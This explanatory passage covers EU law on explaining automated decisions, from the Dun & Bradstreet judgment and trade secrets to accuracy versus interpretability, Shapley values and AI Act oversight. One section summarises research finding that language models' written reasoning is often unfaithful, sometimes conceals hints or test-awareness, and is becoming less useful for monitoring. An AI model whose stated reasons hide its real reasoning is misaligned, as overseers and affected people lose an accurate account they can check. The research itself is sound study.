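The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the company used. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse it from this duty. If D&B had calculated one result for CK and another for the operator, it also had to explain the difference.

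Sending CK only the formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because either could be complete and correct and still leave her unable to tell why she was refused. For profiling of this kind, the CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. CK might learn, for example, that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

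A counterfactual is short, and the person can often check the fact it mentions. But several changes might each have reversed the refusal, and the company chooses which one to report. If living in a different district would also have got CK the contract, she would have a strong reason to suspect discrimination, but D&B could mention only how long she had lived at her address.

Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, regards the judgment as unexpectedly resolving the debate over whether a right to explanation exists. But *Going beyond computer says no* (2026) points out that the Court did not settle what counts as meaningful in practice, and proposes filling the gap with guidelines that draw on computer science and the work of US standards agencies.

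### Trade secrets and other people's data

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A credit-scoring formula can easily qualify, because competitors could copy it and customers who knew its exact thresholds could adjust their data to pass. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted raises a different problem, because it would contain data about other people.

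Under Austrian law, there was as a rule no right of access if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state cannot fix in advance the result of a balancing exercise that must be done case by case. The right of access is not absolute, but protecting secrets must not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

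If a company such as D&B thinks that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, the Court requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, rather than decide for itself what to withhold. The authority or court weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It can order full, partial or no disclosure of the protected details, as long as the person still receives a meaningful explanation.

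The United States takes a considerably different approach. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that US courts accepted COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, even though it was proprietary and unexplained, as long as the decision had a separate rationale. But according to the paper, European explanations will probably not be much better, because secrecy, technical limits and communication problems can together reduce an explanation to the minimum that the law demands and the technology allows.

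### Whether an explanation lets people contest a decision

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents more than 40 national consumer groups, sees the right to an explanation mainly as a way of enforcing other rights. Its paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the CJEU's reading of the GDPR should also apply to Article 86 of the AI Act, since both provisions use the word "meaningful" and both exist to make other rights usable. The paper asks for official guidelines under which an explanation would help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight. They could then complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

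BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should have to say why within a short, fixed period. If guidelines prove too weak, BEUC wants the EU to consider changing the law.

The demand for reasoned refusals is the easiest to justify, because an applicant who hears only that Article 86 does not apply cannot tell whether the chain uses an exempt tool or is ignoring the law. The other demands go beyond the text of the article, which gives people a right to obtain an explanation but does not require the chain to volunteer one. Guidelines cannot change that. The "main elements" of a rejection also don't naturally include how the supplier validated its software, which the chain may not know. A complaint under Article 85 guarantees less than BEUC's plan needs, because the authority must take the complaint into account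 but the article does not entitle the person to a ruling.

Ljubiša Metikoš, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, raises a more basic objection in *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), a commentary on the judgment. Metikoš calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions, because the Court confirmed their right to an explanation but excluded in-depth technical information and added a burdensome balancing procedure.

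Metikoš (2025) argues in *A Procedural Sedative* that companies write and select the explanations themselves and have an interest in avoiding responsibility. For an opaque model, explanation methods can produce several contradictory accounts of the same output, so even the company may not know which is true. Metikoš writes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation, but not to an accurate one. An agreeable explanation may calm people without giving them anything they could use to challenge the decision. And because data protection authorities are already overloaded, a company can gain a long delay by claiming a trade secret.

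The point about delay is hard to dispute after CK's experience. The point about accuracy needs qualification, because the CJEU requires companies to explain the principles "actually applied", so a false explanation breaches the GDPR. But CK may have no way of knowing whether an explanation is true unless an authority or court examines the calculation. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be broad enough for her to verify it herself, and the CJEU did not adopt that test.

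Metikoš's reading of the ban on bare formulas is also stricter than the judgment requires. The Court held that a formula is not a sufficient explanation, but it did not rule out showing a person one in addition to a plain explanation. Radtke reads the judgment as leaving disclosure of the algorithm to the balancing procedure when someone needs the algorithm to assess what the company has told them. CK's lawyer could therefore still ask for the formula, although a court might show it only to an expert.

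Other critics doubt that even a perfect explanation would be enough. Mike (2026) considers explainable AI legally necessary for contesting decisions under the GDPR but insufficient without genuine human oversight, a right to challenge the result and prior assessments of the effect on data protection. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) emphasises that decision-makers are responsible for the accuracy of the input data, and that the right to contest is meaningless if people cannot get the information they need to exercise it. For example, a job applicant might receive a perfect explanation of how the model treated a two-year gap in her CV when the gap came from a misread date. Even if she spots the error, she needs someone at the company with the authority to reopen her case.

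There is still a good case for limits. The CJEU balances data protection against other fundamental rights, and the GDPR expressly respects the freedom to conduct a business. Other customers did not agree to have their scores disclosed so that CK could check hers. The expert's formula and intervals might also have overwhelmed her with detail she could not use.

These three arguments differ in strength. Privacy is a serious reason to keep other customers' scores from CK, but a judge or independent expert can compare them without showing her any names. Secrecy can justify withholding an exact formula, but not which of her own data counted against her. Intelligibility is a reason to give her a plain explanation first, but it doesn't justify withholding the technical version from someone who asks for it and has an expert to read it.

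### One rejection and three explanations

Suppose the tool that gave the applicant for the branch manager job 41 points starts everyone at 60. It added 8 for her management diploma, took away 15 for the two-year gap in her employment and took away 12 because she had never run a budget:

60 + 8 − 15 − 12 = 41

The recruiter saw only the five highest scores out of 300, and the fifth was 63. The applicant was not among the five, and she, the recruiter and an engineer at the supplier all want to know why.

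| | Engineer | Recruiter | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the tool faulty? | Should I rely on this score? | Was this fair, and what can I dispute? |
| When the answer is useful | Before sale and during monitoring | Before the decision | After the decision |
| What the explanation contains | Model version, input data, the full calculation, error rates and results for different groups | The main factors, the tool's known weaknesses and what it cannot see | The software's role, her data, the main reasons and how to challenge them |
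| Main legal basis | Article 11, for the file that authorities can inspect | Article 13 | Article 86 or GDPR Article 15(1)(h) |

The engineer also checks how the tool treated other applicants. Suppose that in 10,000 past applications it had penalised 24% of the women for an employment gap but only 8% of the men. That could be indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The engineer would then test whether gaps predict job performance, and how much worse the rankings would be without the penalty.

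Those statistics are less useful to the recruiter than a short warning that the tool took off 15 points for a gap and cannot distinguish parental leave from other absences. The recruiter can then look at the CV and decide whether the deduction makes sense. This has to happen before the rejection goes out, and the tool would also have to show the warning for applicants outside the top five.

The applicant needs to know that software ranked her and that the recruiter looked at only five people. She also needs the two main reasons for her score and the name of someone who can correct her data or reconsider her application. From a counterfactual explanation, she would learn that she would have scored 56 with only the gap removed, 53 with only budget experience added, and 68 with both changes. Only a score of 68 would have put her on the list.

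One text cannot do all this. The engineer's version contains the supplier's formula and data about thousands of other people, and it is too long for a recruiter to read for each of 300 applicants. The applicant's version is too short to reveal a pattern across applications, and it could even mislead her about her rights. If the chain truthfully told her that she would have missed the shortlist without the gap too, she might conclude that the penalty was not worth disputing. But the penalty could still be discriminatory, and it might have kept another woman from getting the job.

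The supplier should therefore generate all three explanations from the same stored calculation, and the chain should tell applicants about known problems with any factor that lowered their score. The explanations can differ in length and detail, but they must not contradict one another. D&B sent CK a very good credit rating after its assessment had led a phone operator to refuse her a €10 contract.

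## Whether explainable models are less accurate

Under Article 15, a high-risk AI system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout its lifecycle. Article 13 requires output that deployers can interpret. Neither article specifies which requirement takes priority if nobody can interpret the most accurate model, and neither gives a figure for appropriate accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and providers must declare their system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

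The two requirements conflict only if interpretable models really are less accurate. Whether they are depends mostly on the kind of data.

### What an additive model can represent

Among interpretable models, additive models are the strongest rivals to opaque ones. They have this form:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The inputs x₁ to xₙ are facts about a case, such as the length of an employment gap. The number b is a starting value, and each function turns one fact into points. The branch manager applicant's score of 41 (60 + 8 − 15 − 12) came from a model of this kind. In a linear model every function is a straight line, but in other additive models the functions can be curves, so the penalty for a gap could rise steeply during the first year and then level off. An engineer can draw each curve and check whether it makes sense.

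In this basic form, one fact cannot change the effect of another. Suppose an employment gap predicts poor performance only in applicants who have never run a budget. Let x₁ be 1 for a gap and x₂ be 1 for no budget experience, so that the correct penalty is x₁ times x₂. If all four combinations are equally common, the additive model with the smallest squared error is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Its penalty is off by 0.25 for every combination. For example, someone with only a gap gets 0.25 instead of 0, and someone with both problems gets 0.75 instead of 1.

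Adding a term for the pair, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), removes the error. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, can include such terms, and an engineer can draw them as contour maps. Terms for three or more facts would be much harder to draw.

Boosted trees learn combinations automatically. The training software builds a small decision tree, finds where the predictions are wrong, builds another tree to correct them, and repeats this hundreds of times. Each tree can test several facts in turn, so the effect of a gap can depend on many other facts. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step after each, and by the last layer the effect of each input may depend on every other input. Both can represent the gap-and-budget rule exactly or very nearly, but nobody can read the resulting model.

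### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The current dispute began with *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin criticised a widely copied chart from a US defence research programme that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

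Rudin's claim concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as ages, debts and past convictions. Rudin writes that when such data is well prepared, boosted trees and neural networks often perform no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. One example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found flaws in the data and false assumptions about how the data was produced, and correcting them improved accuracy significantly.

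Another example is COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes are just as accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. A benchmark that uses the same data for every model does not capture this advantage of simple models.

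Rudin concluded from this that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule and predicts that it would all but end the use of black boxes for such decisions.

The grid project is good evidence that interpretable models can help engineers improve their data, but it is only one project, and engineers can also find data errors using an opaque model. Measuring how often interpretable models match opaque ones in accuracy requires a comparison across many datasets.

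### The gap on tabular data

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 sets of tabular data (data in rows and columns). After 68,500 training runs, the paper concluded that there was "no strict trade-off". Opaque models could still be modestly more accurate on average. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), an earlier study by Johansson and colleagues found such an advantage for opaque combinations of models across 16 classification tasks from drug research, but the loss of accuracy from choosing an interpretable model was limited.

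*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent comparison. It examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. It rates models on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. On each dataset, the model with the smaller error beats the other, and a model with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of such comparisons. The error measure is based on ranking quality for yes-or-no outcomes, the quality of the predicted probabilities for outcomes with more than two classes, and squared error for quantities.

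*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 leaderboard, which had 99 entries. The win rates below follow from the ratings.

| Model | Kind | Elo rating | Expected wins against the additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque, pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 98% |
| RealMLP | Opaque neural network | 1,476 | 78% |
| LightGBM | Opaque boosted trees | 1,410 | 71% |
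| EBM | Additive | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest | Opaque combination of trees | 1,173 | 39% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 988 | 18% |

These ratings are for versions that researchers tuned and then combined from several training runs, except for Kumo-Tabular, which ran on its default settings. The additive model beats the random forest, so an opaque model is not automatically more accurate. However, the additive model loses to boosted trees in about seven out of ten comparisons.

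The opaque models have also improved quickly. Erickson and colleagues launched the benchmark in 2025 with 16 models, of which RealMLP is the highest-rated. Newer models now hold the top ten places, and all ten are tabular foundation models. Developers train a model of this kind once on a huge number of tables. It then uses the labelled examples in a new dataset to predict the missing values without further training. Kruschel and colleagues drew their conclusion before these models existed, so it no longer describes the best opaque model.

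An Elo rating reflects how often a model wins, however small the margin, so a model that was better in the third decimal place on every dataset would win every time. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures the size of the gap. An opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model fitted to the same outcomes. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random person with the outcome, such as a borrower who defaults, above a random person without it.

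Out of 1,000 such pairs, the opaque model puts 917 in the right order and the additive model 900. An opponent of black boxes can describe the gap as less than 2% of pairs, while a supplier of them can describe it as 17% fewer mistakes, because the opaque model gets 83 pairs wrong and the additive model 100. Both descriptions are right, and an authority that sees only one may get the wrong impression.

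The simplest models are worth trying too, at least for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to shortlist someone. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, EBMs and methods that search for a formula were clearly ahead, and linear models came last. In the 79 yes-or-no tasks, the EBM was only slightly ahead, and the results of most other methods overlapped heavily. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best, so a supplier has to try several on its own data.

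Results on another benchmark, BeyondArena, support the same conclusion. Unlike TabArena, it includes tasks where a model must predict later cases from earlier ones, which matters because next year's applicants may differ from last year's. Cheng and colleagues report that a tuned linear model is 194 points behind tuned boosted trees on BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets. The linear model should therefore still win about one comparison in four.

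Additive models, known in the trade as "glass-box models", are not always easy to read. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the contour maps an EBM learns for pairs of inputs are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the field. Koike restricted each pair to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six benchmarks, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs, and close in accuracy to those with pairs. Six benchmarks are few, but the results suggest that a supplier can make an additive model much easier to read without losing much accuracy.

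On tabular data, explainable models are less accurate on average, though the gap is usually modest and on some datasets they are no less accurate. The gap matters when small differences in ranking affect many people or a lot of money.

### Images and language

The accuracy gap is much wider for images and text. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says deep neural networks are generally the best models when data is plentiful.

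Additive models are unsuited to images and text because they score each pixel or word separately. A single pixel means nothing by itself. If a tumour appears three pixels further to the left on a scan, the values of many pixels change, but the diagnosis stays the same. Words also depend on their context, since "experienced" counts in an applicant's favour unless "hardly" comes before it. No additive model can assess a reference letter as accurately as a large language model.

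A supplier can limit the problem by splitting the work between two models. A language model could read the letter and fill in a short form with details such as the applicant's years of experience and the size of the budget they managed, and an additive model could turn the form into a score. A recruiter can check the form against the letter, and the explanation of the score is exact. However, the score leaves out anything the form has no field for, such as an unusual recommendation.

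### Shapley values

A supplier that keeps an opaque model needs a post-hoc explanation, one that separate software works out afterwards. A common tool is SHAP, which builds on a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the inputs take the place of the members, and the model's output takes the place of the earnings. The contribution of input i is:

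φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain i. There are n inputs in total, and |S| is the number in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the person's real values and all others have the values of a reference case, called the baseline. The last bracket is the change in output when input i switches from its baseline value to its real one. The fraction is the share of all possible switching orders in which exactly the members of S switch before i.

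The software switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to the person's actual values and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's contribution is its average change over all possible orders of switching. The contributions always add up to the difference between the person's output and the baseline output. Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so the software normally uses shortcuts or estimates.

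The result depends on the baseline. Under the penalty f = x₁x₂ used earlier, an applicant with both an employment gap and no budget experience is at (1,1), so her penalty is 1.

Suppose the baseline is (0,0), someone with no gap who has run a budget. If the gap changes first, the output stays at 0, and changing budget experience then raises it to 1. If budget experience changes first, the output stays at 0 until the gap changes and raises it to 1. Each input's average contribution is 0.5.

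Now suppose the baseline is (1,0), someone who also has a gap but has run a budget. Both people have a gap, so that feature never changes and is assigned 0. Budget experience is assigned the full change in output, from 0 to 1, whichever feature is considered first.

| Baseline | Credit to the gap | Credit to missing budget experience |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0): no gap, has run a budget | 0.5 | 0.5 |
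| (1,0): gap, has run a budget | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1): no gap, has never run a budget | 1 | 0 |

The model and the rejection are the same in all three rows, yet the chain could truthfully tell the applicant that her main problem was the gap, that it was her lack of budget experience, or that both counted equally. If the gap was parental leave, a letter based on the baseline (1,0) would omit the reason she could challenge as discriminatory.

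None of the three answers is wrong, because each compares her with a different person. People also choose a comparison when they explain things to one another. Many tools average over a sample of people instead of using a single baseline, but someone still has to choose the sample. A supplier should therefore set the baseline before seeing any cases and name it in every explanation.

An additive model still requires a comparison. If the penalty were x₁ + x₂, a baseline of (1,0) would still give the gap no credit. But the supplier can publish the full table of points, which the applicant's lawyer can use to make any comparison. With an opaque model, the lawyer depends on the supplier to run the software again.

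### Disagreement and faithfulness

Different explanation methods can also contradict each other on the same baseline. Suppose a tool rejects anyone who has a gap or lacks budget experience, and the applicant has both problems. A simple method changes one input at a time. She is still rejected if only one problem is removed, so neither input seems to matter. Shapley values with the baseline (0,0) give each input 0.5. Researchers call such conflicts the disagreement problem, as in the title of *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). An applicant who gets only one result cannot know that another method would give a different one.

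Both methods in this example describe the model correctly, but some explanations do not. Rudin thinks some inaccuracy is unavoidable, because an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

Agreement on the output is not enough either, because the explanation may use different inputs. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation could rely on race even if COMPAS did not. COMPAS might still disadvantage black defendants through age and criminal history, but a lawyer would have to argue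 that case differently.

With images, an explanation may show too little to be useful. One common method highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the result. Rudin shows a photo of a husky in which nearly the same areas are highlighted for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Similarly, a doctor who sees a bright patch over a tumour learns which pixels were relevant but not how the model used them.

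The results are more encouraging for tabular data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns explanations back into a predictor and measures how much accuracy is lost. When inputs were as correlated as is typical in tabular data, the loss was 1–2% of R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. The loss grows as inputs become more closely related, as with age and years of work experience. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations keeps its accuracy advantage and loses little of what an interpretable model would have shown.

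This weakens Rudin's argument but does not refute it. An imperfect explanation can be very good, but the measurement is an average over many people. An explanation method can score well on it and still give one applicant the wrong reason, and the chain owes its explanation to that applicant.

The same paper also reports how easily a mundane error can make an explanation wrong. The researchers used LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to similar cases. When they read its results from the obvious place in the software's output, every explanation was reversed, so factors that raised a score appeared to lower it. They noticed the error and added an automatic test using a model for which they already knew the right answer. A supplier could run the same kind of test before sending explanations to anyone.

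### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can explain its output in fluent prose. Many also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If those steps described the computation that led to the answer, a language model would be among the easiest systems to explain.

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering or removing that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four methods that Lanham and colleagues developed: asking for an answer without the reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after a serious mistake is inserted, it probably did not depend on the reasoning. Rewording the reasoning should not change the answer. According to the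 same paper, Turpin and colleagues found that the written reasoning sometimes justifies an answer that was already fixed.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a related test to 16 leading models of early 2026. The test removed one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive and solving school-level maths problems. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, scored higher. But on film reviews, Grok-4's reasoning mode scored lower than its ordinary mode.

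The paper calls the unnecessary steps "decorative", which is a little harsh. A model can classify a short film review without writing out any reasoning, and an unnecessary step can still be true. If a recruiter gave three good reasons for a rejection and any two would have been enough, no single reason would be necessary in this sense. But the low figures mean that nobody can assume the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

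Other researchers put a hint, such as the user's own guess, into an exam question and check whether a model that adopts the hinted answer mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one such study, which found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training but used only one kind of hint and one exam. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that unfaithful reasoning is common in ordinary use, without a planted hint.

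Newer models may make the problem worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their computation without writing it down, the text becomes a less complete account of that computation.

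The alternative is to look inside the model. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In December 2026 it announced that it had shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

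*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that translates a language model's internal activity into text. The method trains two copies of the model together. One describes a list of internal numbers in words, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

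Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding individual neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence that networks mix up unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, agree that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Their single-neuron detectors for harmful text worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose.

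These results are encouraging for engineers who look for dangerous behaviour, because a clue that is right most of the time is valuable to them. But an applicant needs the main reasons for one decision, and knowing what a neuron responds to does not show how much an employment gap lowered her score.

For now, a supplier can learn more by changing the input. Suppose a language model's output gives the applicant 41 points and lists her lack of budget experience as the reason. The supplier deletes the two-year gap from her CV, runs the model several times to allow for random variation, and gets about 65 points each time. When it instead adds budget experience to the original CV, the score is 44. The stated reason therefore had little effect on the score, and the main reason was missing from the output. This test requires no access to the model's internals, but it finds only the factors that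 someone thinks to change.

### Whether the AI Act forces a less accurate model

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, not the highest available, so a provider can choose an additive model that ranks applicants slightly worse, declare its accuracy and comply. Article 13 does not require an interpretable model either. A provider may combine an opaque model with instructions and post-hoc explanations. It does not have to prove that no interpretable model could do the job, which Rudin's rule would require.

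Accuracy can sometimes take priority over explainability. If an additive model missed many more tumours than a neural network, its provider would struggle to show that it was accurate enough for diagnosis, even if the model was easy to read. The neural network's provider can help doctors interpret its output by stating how often it is wrong, for which patients and on which scanners. The right to an individual explanation in Article 86 often does not apply to medical devices, so the network may still be acceptable even though the explanations available for images are weak.

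With tabular data, the legal requirements for accuracy and explainability seldom conflict. The accuracy gap is usually modest, explanations of opaque models can be fairly faithful, and a provider that distrusts those explanations can use a good additive model instead. Article 15 also lends some support to using readable models, because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. An error such as a mistyped date is easier to notice in a model with ten inputs and visible points than in one with 130 inputs.

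The Act is most likely to reduce accuracy when a language model assesses people. Suppose such a model picked better branch managers than any scorecard, but repeated tests that changed its input showed that its stated reasons were wrong. The supermarket chain has a duty to explain rejections, and giving reasons it knows to be wrong does not meet that duty, however accurate the model is. The chain would have to find a method that gives true reasons or use a less accurate model that it can explain.

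## What human oversight the AI Act requires

Even accurate, well-explained AI systems make mistakes, and Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to enable people to deal with them. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. If poor training data makes a CV-ranking tool score women too low, the provider therefore has to address the data and cannot just tell recruiters to watch for the problem.

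Article 26 adds duties for the deployer. The European Union postponed both articles in the AI Omnibus but did not change their wording.

### The provider's part

Under Article 14(3), oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A CV tool that sends rejections by itself needs closer oversight than one that only suggests scores.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a button that puts an applicant back on the shortlist, or instruct the deployer to read a sample of rejected CVs. The provider cannot leave everything to the deployer, because Article 14(4) requires the system to be supplied in a way that gives overseers five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

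| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The recruiter knows that scores are less reliable for people who trained abroad, and notices if everyone's score drops overnight |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | The screen shows the CV before the score |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that 41 is a total of points, not a 41% chance of success |
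| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can restore an applicant, even after the rejection has gone out |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | When the tool stops, applications wait in a queue and nobody receives an automatic rejection |

Awareness of automation bias is much harder to inspect than a stop button, which an inspector can press to see whether it works. Awareness is a state of mind and can fade during an afternoon of routine cases. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) identify this as a challenge for enforcement and point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable awareness, although the deployer sets the overseer's workload and targets.

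### The deployer's part

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. This is stricter than the AI literacy duty that lawmakers softened in the Omnibus, because the recruiters who oversee the CV tool must be competent to do so.

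Authority is the easiest of these conditions to meet formally but not in practice. Suppose the chain gives a recruiter two hours to check 300 rankings, which is 24 seconds each. Her manager asks her to justify every ranking she changes, but none that she accepts. She can override the tool, but her working conditions discourage her from doing so. The Act requires "necessary support", which should include enough time, but Article 26(3) also preserves the chain's freedom to organise its own staff. A supervisory authority would have to decide how tight a schedule can be before it deprives an overseer of real authority.

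The chain must also monitor the tool while using it. If it has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority. It must keep the tool's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

### Approval, monitoring and later review

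A recruiter could approve each of the tool's rejections before it goes out. At four minutes per CV, 300 applications would take her 20 hours, which would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. She could instead let the tool send rejections while she monitors the results, and step in if, say, no applicant over 50 reaches the shortlist. Or she could review 30 of the rejections a week later, which would take two hours, and reopen any that were wrong.

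Article 14 does not name these arrangements, so whether each is lawful depends on what it allows the overseer to do. The Act always permits human approval of every decision, but requires something similar only for remote biometric identification. It permits monitoring if the overseer can override individual results and stop the tool.

It is doubtful whether reviewing decisions afterwards is enough. Article 14(1) requires oversight "during the period in which they are in use", and the chain uses its tool for months, so a weekly review falls within that period. But a recruiter who sees only last week's rejections cannot stop this week's, and by the time she finds a mistake, the job may have gone to someone else. The better reading is that later review can be the main form of oversight only if the deployer can undo a decision without lasting harm and someone can still stop the system in the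 meantime.

Unlike the other arrangements, later review can catch faults that are visible only across many cases. A recruiter who approves rejections one by one may never notice that the tool penalises women for employment gaps three times as often as men. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends several layers of oversight. In its medical example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer looks for declining performance over many patients. A compliance officer who sees a pattern in patients' reports can order the hospital to have the model retrained.

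### Two people for each biometric match

Remote biometric identification systems recognise people from a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who simply agrees with the first catches no extra errors. Suppose a football club may lawfully scan 50,000 spectators for people banned from its stadium, and the system wrongly matches one in 1,000, or 50 per game. If a reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of those matches, five innocent spectators get into trouble. A second reviewer who is equally good and makes independent mistakes would reduce this to an average of one spectator every two games. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees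 with it, the number stays at five per game.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match can do the most damage in these areas, since it may lead to an arrest, but police sometimes have to act before a second officer is available. Article 26(10) still provides a weaker safeguard when police identify people afterwards from recorded images. They may not take a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

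### How effective is "effective"?

Neither article contains a measure of effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with such a requirement. An inspector can check a list of functions, but how well someone uses them depends on that person, the task and the workplace.

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding levels. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, people detect the system's errors and decide whether to override it. At the highest, called synergy, the person and the system together perform better than either would alone.

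Suppose the CV tool misjudges 30 of 300 applicants, and a recruiter without the tool would misjudge 25. If she uses the tool, corrects 18 of its errors and overrides five correct results, 30 − 18 + 5 = 17 errors remain. This is synergy, because the two together make fewer errors than either would alone. If she still corrects 18 errors but overrides 20 correct results, 32 errors remain, which is worse than the tool alone. Both performances would rate equally in a chain that counts only successful corrections.

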